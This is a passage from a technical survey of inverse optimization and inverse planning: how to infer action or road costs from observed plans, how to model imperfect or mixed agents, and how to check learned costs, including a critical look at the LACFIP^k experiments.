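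The total change can't be smaller than the excess, because changing one road's cost by some amount changes the gap between two routes by at most that amount. To show that a total change equal to the excess is enough, let Φ(v) be the lowest estimated cost of reaching v, and lower the cost of each road from u to v on the observed route to Φ(v) − Φ(u). Here Φ is 0 at A, 2 at B and 3 at C, so A–B stays at 2 and B–C falls from 2 to 1. The two routes then cost the same, with a total change of 1.

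Ahuja and Orlin derive the same method from their general theory. It requires a single run of a shortest-path algorithm, which takes time proportional to m + n log n for n places and m roads. If some estimates are more reliable than others, the observer can weight each change. The inverse problem then becomes finding the lowest-cost way to send a flow through the network, which efficient algorithms can also solve.

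The formula doesn't guarantee positive costs. Suppose every road on the small map has an estimated cost of 1 and the driver takes A–B–C–D. That route costs 3 and the cheapest routes cost 2, an excess of 1, so the formula gives a total change of 1. The method makes this change by lowering B–C to 0. If every road must cost at least 1, the observer can't lower any cost and has to raise both A–C and B–D, for a total change of 2. When costs must be positive, as Morales and colleagues require, the excess is therefore a lower limit on the total change.

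When the estimates are whole numbers, the smallest change for one route can also consist of whole numbers. This may not be possible when the same correction must work for several sets of costs. Suppose a service has separate estimates for rush hour and night, and wants one correction per road that makes the observed route optimal at both times. Bérczi and colleagues give an example with whole-number estimates in which the smallest total change is 1.5, but whole-number corrections require a total change of at least 2.

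### When small whole numbers are required

Whole-number costs matter in telecommunications networks. Many of these networks send data along the path with the smallest total of link lengths, and an administrator can choose those lengths to steer the traffic. The lengths have to be positive whole numbers, and in one common system they can't exceed 63. Ahmadian and colleagues study how to choose them so that the intended paths are the only shortest ones and the largest length is as small as possible.

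Ahmadian and colleagues give an efficient exact method for paths between one pair of places. It first solves the problem allowing fractions, then rounds the numbers Φ attached to the places. Rounding each cost separately could break ties between intended routes. For example, routes with costs of 1.5 + 1.5 and 1 + 2 tie at 3, but rounding every cost up gives totals of 4 and 3. If the Φ values along the first route are 0, 1.5 and 3, rounding 1.5 up to 2 makes its costs 2 + 1, so the routes still tie.

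With several pairs of places, each pair has its own numbers, and one rounding of the costs may not suit them all. Ahmadian and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Even an efficient method that always kept the largest length below 1.5 times the smallest possible value would imply that P = NP. If the paths for different pairs share no places, Ahmadian and colleagues can efficiently find lengths whose maximum is at most 1 above the smallest possible, although finding the exact minimum is still NP-hard.

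These conditions resemble those for a strict cost function, which also uses positive whole numbers and rules out ties. But Morales and colleagues minimise the total cost rather than the largest, and allow the program to leave out some plans, so the hardness result doesn't directly apply.

Two other variants that Zhang and colleagues list are also NP-hard. In the first, an observer who believes that most estimates are exactly right might want to change as few of them as possible, however large each change is. This is much harder than minimising the total change. In the second, the observer knows the length of the cheapest route between several pairs of places but not the routes themselves, like someone who knows how long the best trips take but never sees which way the drivers go.

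An observer who only wants to predict plans can avoid the difficulty with whole numbers. Once the observer knows which observed plans should be optimal, a linear program finds fractional costs, which the observer can scale up to whole numbers. These may be large, which is a problem for a network with a limit of 63 but not for a planner.

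## Allowing for imperfect plans and several agents

Suppose a driver on the small map makes ten trips from A to C, nine through B and one along the direct road. An observer who assumes that all ten were optimal must conclude that the two routes cost the same. The observer would conclude the same if the driver had gone through B five times or only once, and so ignores the nine-to-one split, which is the best evidence of what the driver prefers.

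Morales and colleagues leave nearly optimal plans to future work. Other researchers have dealt with imperfect behaviour by counting the plans that aren't optimal, adding up how far those plans' costs exceed the optimal cost, or treating the agent's choice as partly random.

### Counting imperfect plans and measuring excess cost

A maximal cost function makes as many of the observed plans optimal as possible, ignoring how far the others are from optimal. This suits a record in which most plans are optimal and a few are badly wrong, for example because the driver missed a turn. It works poorly for a driver who is always slightly off, since there may be few optimal plans to count.

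The observer can allow a tolerance w by changing the first constraint of the program to

c(π) ≤ (1 + w) c(π′) + M(1 − z(π, π′)).

In the three-place conflict, one driver went from A to B through C and from A to C through B. With w = 0.1, the observer can count both trips as good enough by giving the two roads from A a cost of 10 and the roads between B and C a cost of 1, because each trip then costs 11 and its direct alternative costs 10. But the observer learns less when the tolerance is large. With w = 1, equal costs for all roads on the small map would already account for the trip A–B–C, so the observer would learn nothing from it.

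The tolerance can itself be estimated. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) estimates the amount of suboptimality together with the unknown parameters from noisy measurements of suboptimal solutions. It also proves that two earlier methods that might seem able to do this are inconsistent, meaning that their estimates need not approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

Instead of setting a limit, the observer can penalise each plan's excess cost, e(π), which is its cost minus that of the cheapest plan for the same task. (Regret is the same difference under the agent's true costs, which the observer doesn't know.) The observer minimises Σ e(π) subject to

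c(π) ≤ c(π′) + e(π) for every alternative π′,

with every action cost at least 1. This is a linear program without any variables restricted to 0 or 1, so it is much easier to solve than the counting version.

In the three-place conflict, adding the two constraints shows that the excesses must total at least CB + BC, which is at least 2. The observer can reach this minimum by giving each trip an excess of 1, or by making one trip optimal and giving the other an excess of 2. Both solutions have the same sum, but minimising the sum of squared excesses favours the first, because 1 + 1 is less than 0 + 4, while minimising the number of suboptimal trips favours the second.

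*Inverse Optimization: Theory and Applications* (2021) distinguishes this absolute excess from a relative one, the ratio of the plan's cost to the lowest cost. It notes that both often lead to tractable problems but lack statistical guarantees. In the example of the ten trips from A to C, the total excess is 0 if the two routes tie, so the penalty leads to the same false tie as before.

Requiring a margin, as Ratliff and colleagues did, breaks the tie but doesn't measure how strong the preference is. If each observed route should cost at least 1 less than the other, and the observer minimises the total shortfall, the direct road costs exactly 1 more than the route through B. The difference would still be 1 if the driver had gone through B six times out of ten.

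### Treating the choice of plan as random

The third approach gives every plan a probability, which falls as its cost rises:

P(π) = exp(−β c(π)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−β c(π′)).

The sum runs over all the plans for the task, including π, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, which is at least 0, measures how strongly the agent favours cheaper plans. For the trip from A to D under the hidden costs, the three routes have these probabilities:

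| Route | Cost | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| A–C–D | 4 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| A–B–D | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

When β is 0, the driver ignores costs. As β grows, the driver becomes almost certain to take a route with the lowest cost, choosing evenly among any that tie.

Dividing one plan's probability by another's removes Z and leaves

P(π₁) / P(π₂) = exp(β (c(π₂) − c(π₁))).

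An observer can therefore estimate a cost difference from how often the driver takes each route. If the driver goes from A to C through B on nine trips out of ten and directly on the other, the estimate of β(AC − AB − BC) is log 9 ≈ 2.2. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1.05, but a hundred trips split ninety to ten would reduce the error to about 0.33.

To compare this with the earlier penalties, write c\* for the lowest cost of any plan for the task. Fitting the model means minimising −log P(π), added up over the observed plans, and

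−log P(π) = β (c(π) − c\*) + log Σ exp(−β (c(π′) − c\*)).

The first term is the excess cost. The second grows with the number of other plans whose cost is close to the minimum, so ties now add to the penalty. For the ten trips, the total penalty is 6.9 if the costs tie and 3.3 if they differ by 2.2.

Frequencies can also show whether the driver saves more by avoiding A–C or B–D, which optimal trips could not. If the driver chooses with β = 1, about 24% of trips from A to D use A–C and 9% use B–D, so the driver saves more by avoiding B–D. The observer can then correctly predict that most drivers will take A–C–D when B–C closes.

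The observer can't infer β separately from the costs, because only their product appears in the formula. A careful driver with small cost differences behaves exactly like a careless driver with large ones. Adding the same amount to the cost of every route also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If the driver goes through B on all ten trips, a larger cost difference always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit unless the observer adds a prior or another restraint.

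Redundant actions no longer make a plan impossible to fit. In the blocks example, the agent used two unnecessary actions to move a block. If each costs 1 and β = 1, the plan is about 14% (exp(−2)) as likely as the same plan without them.

### The maximum entropy method

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exponential formula from a principle for handling incomplete information. They developed the method to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Under this principle, an observer who knows some averages, such as how many miles of motorway the drivers use per trip, should assume nothing else about their preferences.

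Let f(π) list the features of a plan. The features can be miles of each type of road, or simply how often each action occurs. Let f̃ be their average over the observed plans. Many probability distributions over plans have this average. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(π) log P(π), which is largest when all plans are equally likely. For a single task, the problem is to maximise the entropy subject to

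Σ P(π) f(π) = f̃ and Σ P(π) = 1.

The standard method gives each condition a multiplier, here θ for the features and ν for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(π) to zero gives

−log P(π) − 1 − θ·f(π) − ν = 0,

and therefore

P(π) = exp(−θ·f(π)) / Z(θ).

The cost of a plan π is θ·f(π), the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The costs are the multipliers that make the averages match. They already include β, so β doesn't appear separately.

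To find θ, the observer maximises the average log probability of the observed plans,

L(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

Its slope in the direction of θ is

∇L(θ) = Σ P(π) f(π) − f̃,

the predicted use of each feature minus the observed use. The fitting rule follows directly. If the model uses a road more often than the driver does, raise that road's cost, and if it uses the road less often, lower the cost. When actions have certain outcomes, L has no false peaks, so small steps of this kind lead to the best fit.

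Suppose the observer starts with a cost of 1 for every road and sees the β = 1 frequencies for trips from A to D. Under the starting costs, A–C and B–D should each appear on 42% of trips, but the driver uses them on 24% and 9%, so both costs should rise, B–D's by more. B–C should appear on 16% of trips, but the driver uses it on 67%, so its cost should fall. With several tasks, the observer computes these differences for each task and adds them up.

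If the agent's true cost is a weighted sum of the same features, matching the averages ensures that a program choosing plans with the fitted probabilities has the same expected cost as the agent, even if it has learned the wrong weights. Ziebart and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Abbeel and Ng. The guarantee covers the tasks on which the averages match, and it fails if the agent cares about a feature that the observer left out.

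Z is a sum over all plans, which would be hopeless to compute by listing them. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination instead. Each place gets a number equal to the sum, over the roads leaving it, of exp(−road cost) times the number at the road's far end. On the small map with D as the destination:

- Z(D) = 1
- Z(C) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368
- Z(B) = e⁻¹ Z(C) + e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.154
- Z(A) = e⁻¹ Z(B) + e⁻³ Z(C) ≈ 0.075

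Each term's share of the total is the probability of taking that road. The driver goes from A to B with probability 0.755 and from B to C with probability 0.881. The product is 0.67, as in the table. A forward pass then gives the expected use of each road.

On maps with loops, this calculation includes routes that go round them, which are usually but not always rare. On the 10 by 10 grid, the number of walks of a given length almost quadruples with each extra move, while at a cost of 1 per move and β = 1, each extra move makes a walk only 2.7 times less likely. Z is then infinite, so the model can't assign probabilities to plans. Allowing only simple plans avoids the problem, but the backward calculation no longer works because it doesn't keep track of where a route has been.

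Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) showed in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithms were also only approximate, and the original team confirmed this. Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact version that handles plans of different lengths, and it recovered rewards better in their experiments. They also gave the method a sounder theoretical basis for actions with uncertain outcomes. For such actions, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(reward) times the probability that the environment produces those outcomes. In classical planning, the second factor is always 1.

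### The same model in transport research

Transport researchers arrived at this model independently, from a different assumption. They assume that the driver always takes the route that is best at the time, but that the observer can't see some of the driver's reasons, such as an errand or a dislike of one junction. They add a random term to each route's cost to represent these hidden factors. If the terms are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the probabilities are exactly the exponential ones, and the model is called the multinomial logit model.

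Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, explain how the two lines of work are related. In the recursive logit model, which Fosgerau and colleagues proposed in 2013, the driver chooses one road at a time, considering both the road itself and the value of everything that can follow it. Multiplying the probabilities of the choices along a route gives the same probability as a logit model over all possible routes. The model is equivalent to that of Ziebart and colleagues, and the value of each place is proportional to the logarithm of its Z.

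The step-by-step choice has to take all later routes into account, not only the best one. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same road. If the driver chooses between the first roads by the best path after each, the path with its own first road gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. The percentages change for the return journey because the paths separate at a different point. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in both directions.

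Traditional transport models avoid summing over all routes by listing a few plausible ones, much as LACFIPᵏ lists k alternatives. Zimmermann and Frejinger tested the effect of shortening the list on a made-up network with 15 paths, simulating travellers for whom each unit of travel time had a cost of 2. With only 5 or 8 paths on the list, plus the one the traveller took, the fit failed to converge and gave travel time the wrong sign, as if travellers preferred slower routes. A list of 12 gave an estimate of 2.06, and both the full list and the recursive model gave 2.15, with standard errors of about 0.15.

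The short lists failed because they included some paths only for the travellers who chose them, so those paths appeared to be chosen every time they were available. Listing too many paths did less harm. When the simulated travellers ignored the three worst paths, the recursive model still estimated 2.04. An observer who combines the random model with a top-k planner will create the same distortion by adding observed plans to a short list of alternatives.

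Similar routes cause another difficulty. Suppose the direct road from A to C has two carriageways and the map treats each as a separate road with a cost of 3. At β = 1, the direct road's share of trips rises from 27% to 42%, although the driver has no new option that matters. The share rises because the model treats the random terms for the two carriageways as independent, when they should be almost identical. Transport researchers have extended the recursive model to allow for shared factors, but the extended models take longer to fit. In one study of cycling routes on a network of 42,384 links, fitting took 1 hour with the basic model and 336 hours with an extended one.

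Planning tasks have many such near-duplicates, because actions that don't affect each other can occur in any order. If two trucks each carry out three actions independently, the actions can be interleaved in 20 ways. The model counts these as 20 plans, so at β = 1 the two-truck solution is as likely as a single plan that costs log 20 ≈ 3 less. An observer can avoid this by treating plans that differ only in the order of independent actions as one.

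### Errors in the record

Recording errors can make a perfectly consistent driver look inconsistent. Suppose the driver always goes through B, but a GPS unit wrongly places one trip in ten on the direct road. Minimising the excess cost again gives the two routes equal costs, even with ten million trips. Fitting the exponential model without correcting for the error gives a cost difference of about 2.2, and more data reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate without correcting it.

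Aswani, Shen and Siddiq treated this as a statistical inference problem in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015). With noisy data, there may be no parameters that make every observed solution optimal, so they looked for methods with consistent estimates, which approach the true values as data accumulate. Their method minimises the squared distance between the observed solutions and those the model predicts, with an adjustment needed to prove consistency.

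Two recent results extend consistency to inverse optimal control, in which the agent steers a system with continuously varying states, such as a pendulum. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, assume that the agent acts optimally and the observer records everything correctly, but that the system responds partly at random. The cost ℓ is a weighted sum of known features, and later costs count for less by a factor α. The method looks for weights and a function V, the expected remaining cost from each state, such that

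ℓ(x, a) + α E[V(next state)] − V(x) ≥ 0

for every state x and action a, with the left-hand side as close as possible to 0 for the observed ones. For a road map without randomness or discounting, this is the condition of one number for each place, with the remaining cost in place of the cost so far.

Wang, Zhang and Ringh approximate V with polynomials, which makes the problem convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. As the number of trials and the order of the polynomials grow, the gap between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour that is optimal under the learned cost disappears. The learned weights approach the true ones only if the solution is unique. For example, an agent that always applies zero force could be minimising either the square or the fourth power of the force.

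A year later, the same team allowed for measurement errors in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026). Minimising violations of the optimality conditions gives inconsistent estimates when the recorded states and actions are noisy, so they correct the averages that the method uses before fitting any costs. For example, if a sensor adds an independent error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, the average squared reading is 4 too high, and the observer can subtract that amount. The observer must know the distribution of the errors, which engineers can obtain by calibrating the sensor. Similarly, an observer who knew that the GPS unit misplaces one trip in ten could conclude that the driver never took the direct road.

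Repeating the observation helps only with certain kinds of error. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) fits a single decision to many noisy records of one optimal decision. If the errors average out to zero, the fitted decision is at most twice as far from the true one as the average of the records is, so it improves with more data. But the errors can't average out if every record is itself a possible decision, as when a driver occasionally takes a different route. With nine trips through B and one direct trip, the average is a mixture of the two routes. A mixture is optimal only under costs that make the routes tie, and collecting more trips doesn't remove this false tie.

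### Limited planning

An agent may also choose a poor plan because finding a better one is difficult, or choose a good plan and carry it out clumsily. The exponential model uses β to account for both. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) separates the two in a system that learns household tasks for a robot from one to three demonstrations.

Unlike the observer on the map, the system assumes a cost for movements, such as their length, and infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes explanations as short programs that specify goals, their order and any constraints. A planner then scores how reasonable the demonstration would have been if each explanation were true. The model uses these scores to revise its proposals, and the process repeats.

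The score rests on two exponential choices. The demonstrator first picks a strategy, such as moving the coaster closer before putting the mug on it, and then picks one of the many movements that carry it out. The second choice has a probability proportional to exp(−β₂ C) for a movement of cost C. The first has a probability proportional to exp(−β₁ F), where

F = −(1/β₂) log(average of exp(−β₂ C)).

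The average is over movements that the planner samples for the strategy, with failures counting as 0. F is therefore low when many of the ways to carry out the strategy have a low cost. If only one movement in a hundred works, at a cost of 1, then with β₂ = 1 the strategy has F = 1 + log 100 ≈ 5.6. A strategy that always works at a cost of 3 has F = 3, so a sensible demonstrator would prefer it even though its lowest cost is higher.

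The planner also generates strategies that the demonstrator could have used but didn't. A detour is evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct plan was available. For example, if the direct road from A to B has a clearly lower cost, a driver who goes through C probably has something to do at C.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on 35 simulated tasks that involved rearranging objects. On the 25 tasks that were mainly spatial, it succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. A version in which the vision-language model revised its own explanations, without scores from the planner, reached 19% and 22%. On the harder tasks, which involved counting and conditions, the full system succeeded 24% of the time after three demonstrations. On a real robot arm, it inferred the intention in three of four tasks. The comparison between the two versions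 suggests that modelling the demonstrator as a planner helps the system learn from extra demonstrations, but it tests the whole scoring method, not the two-level noise model alone.

### Several agents with different costs

Now suppose the ten trips from A to C come from two drivers, one who always goes through B and one who always takes the direct road. A model with one cost function describes them as a single, erratic driver. The alternative is a mixture,

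P(π) = w₁ P₁(π) + w₂ P₂(π) + …,

in which each type of driver has its own costs and makes up a share w of the trips.

Trips from A to C alone can't show which description is correct. Two decided drivers with five trips each produce the same totals as one driver who tosses a coin. The observer needs to know which trips were made by the same driver, or needs trips between other places that reveal the same tastes. If the record identifies the vehicle, ten identical trips by one car are strong evidence of a decided driver, because a driver who tossed a coin would take the same route all ten times with a probability of only about 1 in 500.

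The number of types is usually unknown. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) therefore use a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of groups grow with the data. Under this prior, a new trip joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a probability proportional to a constant. With groups of six and three trips and a constant of 1, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The observer then multiplies each by the probability of the trip under that group's rewards. Choi and Kim search the possible groupings and rewards by random sampling, using the slope of the posterior probability to propose better rewards. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones.

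One agent can also behave like several. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), divide the observations into groups and explain each group with a much simpler reward function than all the observations together would need. According to Morales and colleagues, the method assumes that the reward consists of simple subgoals. A driver who delivers a parcel to C on the way to B, for example, could have one subgoal for each part of the trip.

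Separate groups may be too crude if tastes vary gradually. Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025), in *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems*, represent each route as a point in a space with a few dimensions, often two, where nearby points stand for similar costs. One neural network converts an observed route into a point, and a second converts the point into a cost for every road. An ordinary shortest-path program then finds the lowest-cost route between the same two places, so the output is always a valid route.

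A small change in costs usually leaves the cheapest route unchanged, so the networks would have nothing to learn from. Lahoud and colleagues therefore add random noise to the costs before finding the route, and train the networks to reduce the observed route's excess over the expected cheapest cost. The resulting rule for each road is

change in cost ∝ predicted use − observed use,

just as in the maximum entropy method, except that the predictions come from a planner with noisy costs. A second penalty keeps the points close together. Strengthening it makes the model produce fewer different routes, which removes unusual detours but can also erase real differences between drivers.

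They first tried the model on 6,000 simulated routes from three agents, one of which avoided roads in the south and another roads in the north. The model placed each agent's routes in a separate region, although the routes were not labelled by agent. A similar standard neural network without the shortest-path step grouped the routes by shape instead. On 2,500 ship routes in Danish waters, some of the regions with wider ships corresponded to costs that favour the longer passage through the Great Belt over the Øresund strait. The model's input did not include the ships' widths.

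Lahoud and colleagues also measured how well the model predicts the mix of routes between two places, using a divergence that is 0 for a perfect match. For taxis in San Francisco, the divergence was 0.29, compared with 0.44 for a single cost function plus random noise. The improvement was much smaller for the ships (0.16 to 0.14) and the simulated agents (0.058 to 0.054). For the taxis, at least, a single cost function plus noise clearly misses much of the variation in routes. The test doesn't show whether this variation comes from different drivers or from the same drivers in different traffic.

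The model assumes that each route was optimal under its own costs. Every simple route is optimal under some set of costs, so this assumption alone doesn't rule out any simple route. Only the small number of dimensions and the second penalty keep the model from fitting every mistake as a preference.

### Choosing a noise model

The choice depends mainly on where the imperfections come from. If the recording equipment causes them, the observer should test it on known trips and correct for its errors. If a few plans are badly wrong and the rest are exact, counting is safer than the exponential model. At β = 1, a route that costs 20 more than the cheapest is nearly 500 million times less likely, so a single missed turn could distort all the learned costs. An observer who prefers the exponential model can limit the distortion by assuming that the driver picks a route completely at random on, say,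 1% of trips.

If agents often choose slightly worse plans, and the observer has many plans for similar tasks, the exponential model makes the best use of the data. The observer can also test this model. Taking A–C instead of going through B adds 1 to the hidden cost of a trip, whether the driver stops at C or continues to D. At β = 1, the route through B should be 2.7 times as common as A–C on both trips. If it is 2.7 times as common on the trip to C but 20 times as common on the trip to D, the same cost difference would have to be both 1 and 3, which no cost function allows. Perhaps the driver plans longer trips more carefully, in which case each type of trip needs its own β.

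Other faults produce different errors. If trips by the same vehicle resemble each other more than the model predicts, the record probably contains several types of driver. If the model assigns too many trips to a group of nearly identical routes, it is treating duplicates as separate options. If predictions change when the observer splits one road into two shorter ones with the same total cost, they depend on how the map describes the roads as well as on what the roads cost. If the driver makes the same costly choice every time, as people with a systematic bias do, random noise cannot describe that behaviour, and the model will treat the bias as a preference.

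A wrong model can fit the observed plans as well as the right one. For example, a record in which one trip in ten is direct fits equally well whether the driver sometimes chooses the direct road or the GPS unit sometimes misplaces the car. Under the first explanation, the direct road costs about 2.2 more than the route through B at β = 1, while under the second it could cost any amount more. Driving the route through B a hundred times with the GPS unit switched on would show which explanation is right.

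## Checking the learned costs against the observed plans

Once the observer has chosen a cost function, a planner can solve the original tasks again under those costs, and the observer can compare the new plans with the observed ones. This replanning test works however the observer found the costs. It also catches errors that the learning program cannot detect, such as leaving a lower-cost plan out of its list of alternatives.

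### Three levels of the replanning test

The test has three levels, from lenient to strict:

1. The observed plan costs the same as the planner's plan, so it is optimal.
2. The planner returns the observed plan itself.
3. Every alternative costs more than the observed plan, so nothing ties with it.

A plan that passes level 3 also passes level 2, provided the planner guarantees optimal plans, and a plan that passes level 2 also passes level 1.

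After the driver's single trip from A to C, the smallest learned costs on the small map were 2 for A–C and 1 for every other road. The observed route through B and the direct road both cost 2, so the observed plan passes level 1. It passes level 2 only if the planner returns that route instead of the direct road, and it fails level 3 because the two routes tie. If A–C cost 3, the plan would pass all three levels.

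When plans tie, the level 2 result depends on details unrelated to costs, such as the order in which the map file lists the roads, so two observers with identical costs but different planners could report different scores. On a 10 by 10 grid where every move costs 1, all 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners tie, and a planner that breaks ties at random would almost never return the observed one. Even a trip of three moves across and three moves up has 20 shortest paths. If a plan passes level 1 and fails level 2, the costs may be correct but incomplete.

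Level 1 has the opposite weakness, because costs that create many ties pass it easily. If A–B, B–C and C–D cost 1 and the other two roads cost 2, every trip on the small map is optimal. The observer would score 100% whichever route the driver took, but the costs would not predict which one.

An observer can detect this by counting the tied plans. On a road map, let N(v) be the number of cheapest routes from the start to place v. N is 1 at the start, and elsewhere

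N(v) = Σ N(u),

where the sum covers each road from u to v that ends a cheapest route to v. With the costs just described, N is 1 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 3 at D. All three routes from A to D tie, so a planner that breaks ties at random would return the driver's route a third of the time.

For level 3, the observer can use a top-k planner to find the two cheapest plans and compare their costs. On a road map with whole-number costs, an ordinary route planner also works. The observer slightly raises the cost of each road on the observed route, by less than 1 in total, and plans again. If the planner now finds a cheaper route, that route tied with the observed one before the increase. For example, adding 0.1 to both A–B and B–C raises the cost of the driver's route to 2.2, so the planner switches to the direct road, which costs 2.

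Some plans can never pass level 3 because some of their actions, such as loading two parcels, can be done in a different order for the same total cost under every cost function. Unless the observer treats such reorderings as one plan, the learned costs will fail the test even when they are correct.

Level 1 is the right standard for a driver who doesn't mind which of two routes to take, since both should be optimal. Level 3 suits a driver who has taken the same route many times when others were open. At every level, if the cheapest plan costs 100, a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a plan that costs 101 from one that costs 300. The observer can identify near misses by calculating the percentage by which each failing plan's cost exceeds that of the cheapest plan.

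### The LACFIPᵏ experiments

Morales and colleagues used the replanning test to evaluate LACFIPᵏ, their algorithm that compares each observed plan with up to k alternatives. The results below come from the 2024 version of their paper.

Morales and colleagues chose four domains. Grid is the 10 by 10 grid, and Transport is the package-delivery problem. In Barman, a robot mixes drinks, here three cocktails from three ingredients with four shot glasses. Openstacks is about the order in which a factory makes products for its customers. For each domain, they kept the facts and actions fixed and generated 50 tasks with different initial states and goals. The top-k planner SymK then produced 100 simple plans for each task, giving a pool of 5,000 plans per domain.

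They drew ten random sets of 10 plans, ten of 100 and ten of 1,000 from each pool. They ran LACFIPᵏ on each set with k equal to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, allowing 1,800 seconds and 8 GB of memory per run. The baseline involved no learning and gave every action a cost of 1.

To score a cost function at level 1 of the test, they solved each task optimally under it and counted an observed plan as passing if its cost equalled the optimal cost. The table gives the average share of observed plans that passed, and a dash means no set of that size finished in time.

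| Domain | Plans in the set | All costs 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Grid | 100 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Grid | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Barman | 10 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Barman | 100 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
| Barman | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
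| Openstacks | 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Openstacks | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Openstacks | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Transport | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Transport | 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Transport | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

The method works on small sets of plans in two of the domains. With 10 plans, the share of optimal plans rises from 0.27 to 0.81 in Grid and from 0.17 to 1.00 in Barman. Ten alternatives per plan are enough in Barman, while Grid needs about a thousand.

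With 1,000 plans, the gain disappears in Grid and almost disappears in Barman. Morales and colleagues attribute this to conflicts and redundant actions, but the way they built the sets also contributes. A set of 1,000 plans contains about 20 different plans for each of the 50 tasks, and all 20 can be optimal only if their costs are equal. A set of 10 plans covers about nine tasks on average, so few of its plans need to have equal costs.

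The identical scores of 0.37 in Grid could mean that no cost function does better than equal costs on these sets, or that the algorithm missed alternatives that mattered. Missing alternatives can only make Q, the program's own count of optimal plans, too high. So if Q were also close to 0.37 of the plans, a longer list of alternatives could not raise the score much. Morales and colleagues report only the share of plans that pass the replanning test, not Q.

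### Results below the baseline

The table has several exceptions to Morales and colleagues' claim that their algorithm, LACFIPᵏ, is "consistently better than the baseline". In Grid with 100 plans, LACFIPᵏ scores 0.26 with k = 10 and 0.35 with k = 100, while the equal-cost baseline scores 0.46. LACFIPᵏ also scores slightly below the baseline in some of the larger Openstacks and Transport sets.

On the small map, learning can make the fit worse. Suppose the driver goes A–C–D on two days and A–B–C on a third. If every road costs 1, both trips to D are optimal because they tie with A–B–D at a cost of 2. The trip to C is not optimal, so the baseline scores two out of three. Now suppose the program's list for the trips to D contains A–B–C–D but not A–B–D. The program raises A–C to 2 and counts all three trips as optimal. But when the planner solves the tasks again, A–B–D costs 2 and the driver's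 route to D costs 3. Only the trip to C is still optimal, so the learned costs score one out of three. If the list had included A–B–D, the program would also have raised B–D to 2, and all three trips would have passed.

A top-k planner would list A–B–D early because that route is short, but in Grid the planner can easily leave out one of many equally short routes. An observer can guard against this kind of loss by also running the test with every cost set to 1 and keeping whichever cost function scores higher.

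The exceptions in Grid may rest on very little data. Morales and colleagues average only over the sets that finished, without stating how many did, and the standard deviations for 100 Grid plans are all 0.00. If the share of optimal plans is around 0.46, it should have a standard deviation of about 0.05 across random sets of 100, so these averages probably come from a single set. That weakens the evidence that LACFIPᵏ can fall below the baseline, and equally the evidence for its small gain at k = 1,000, from 0.46 to 0.49. Elsewhere, the spread is suspiciously wide. In Barman with 100 plans, for example, the baseline's standard deviation is 0.30, when random draws from one pool should give about 0.04.

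### Strict solutions and refined costs

Morales and colleagues repeated the experiment for strict cost functions, which are meant to leave no ties. With 10 Grid plans, equal costs score only 0.02, because most trips on a grid have several shortest routes. LACFIPᵏ scores 0.08, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.76 as k rises from 10 to 10,000. The last two scores are close to the best possible. Only one plan per task can be cheaper than all others, and a set of 10 plans covers about nine tasks, so at most about nine of the plans can meet the strict condition.

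Outside Grid, the strict version almost always fails, averaging 0.00 everywhere except for one size of set in Transport, where it averages 0.10. The gap between the two versions is especially large in Barman, where the ordinary version made every plan in the 10-plan sets optimal. The strict version probably fails mainly because plans can be reordered. A robot that prepares several drinks can do many steps in a different order, and two orders of the same actions have the same total cost whatever the action costs are. Grid doesn't have this problem, because each move between two positions is a separate action and two different routes never use exactly the same moves.

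The strict results for large sets are hard to interpret. With 50 tasks, at most 50 plans in a set of 1,000, one per task, can be cheaper than all their alternatives, a share of 0.05. Yet in Grid, when LACFIPᵏ started from existing costs with k = 10, the reported strict average for sets of 1,000 is 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The ordinary version, whose condition is easier to meet, scored 0.37. The strict average must therefore have been calculated with some ties allowed or over only part of the plans.

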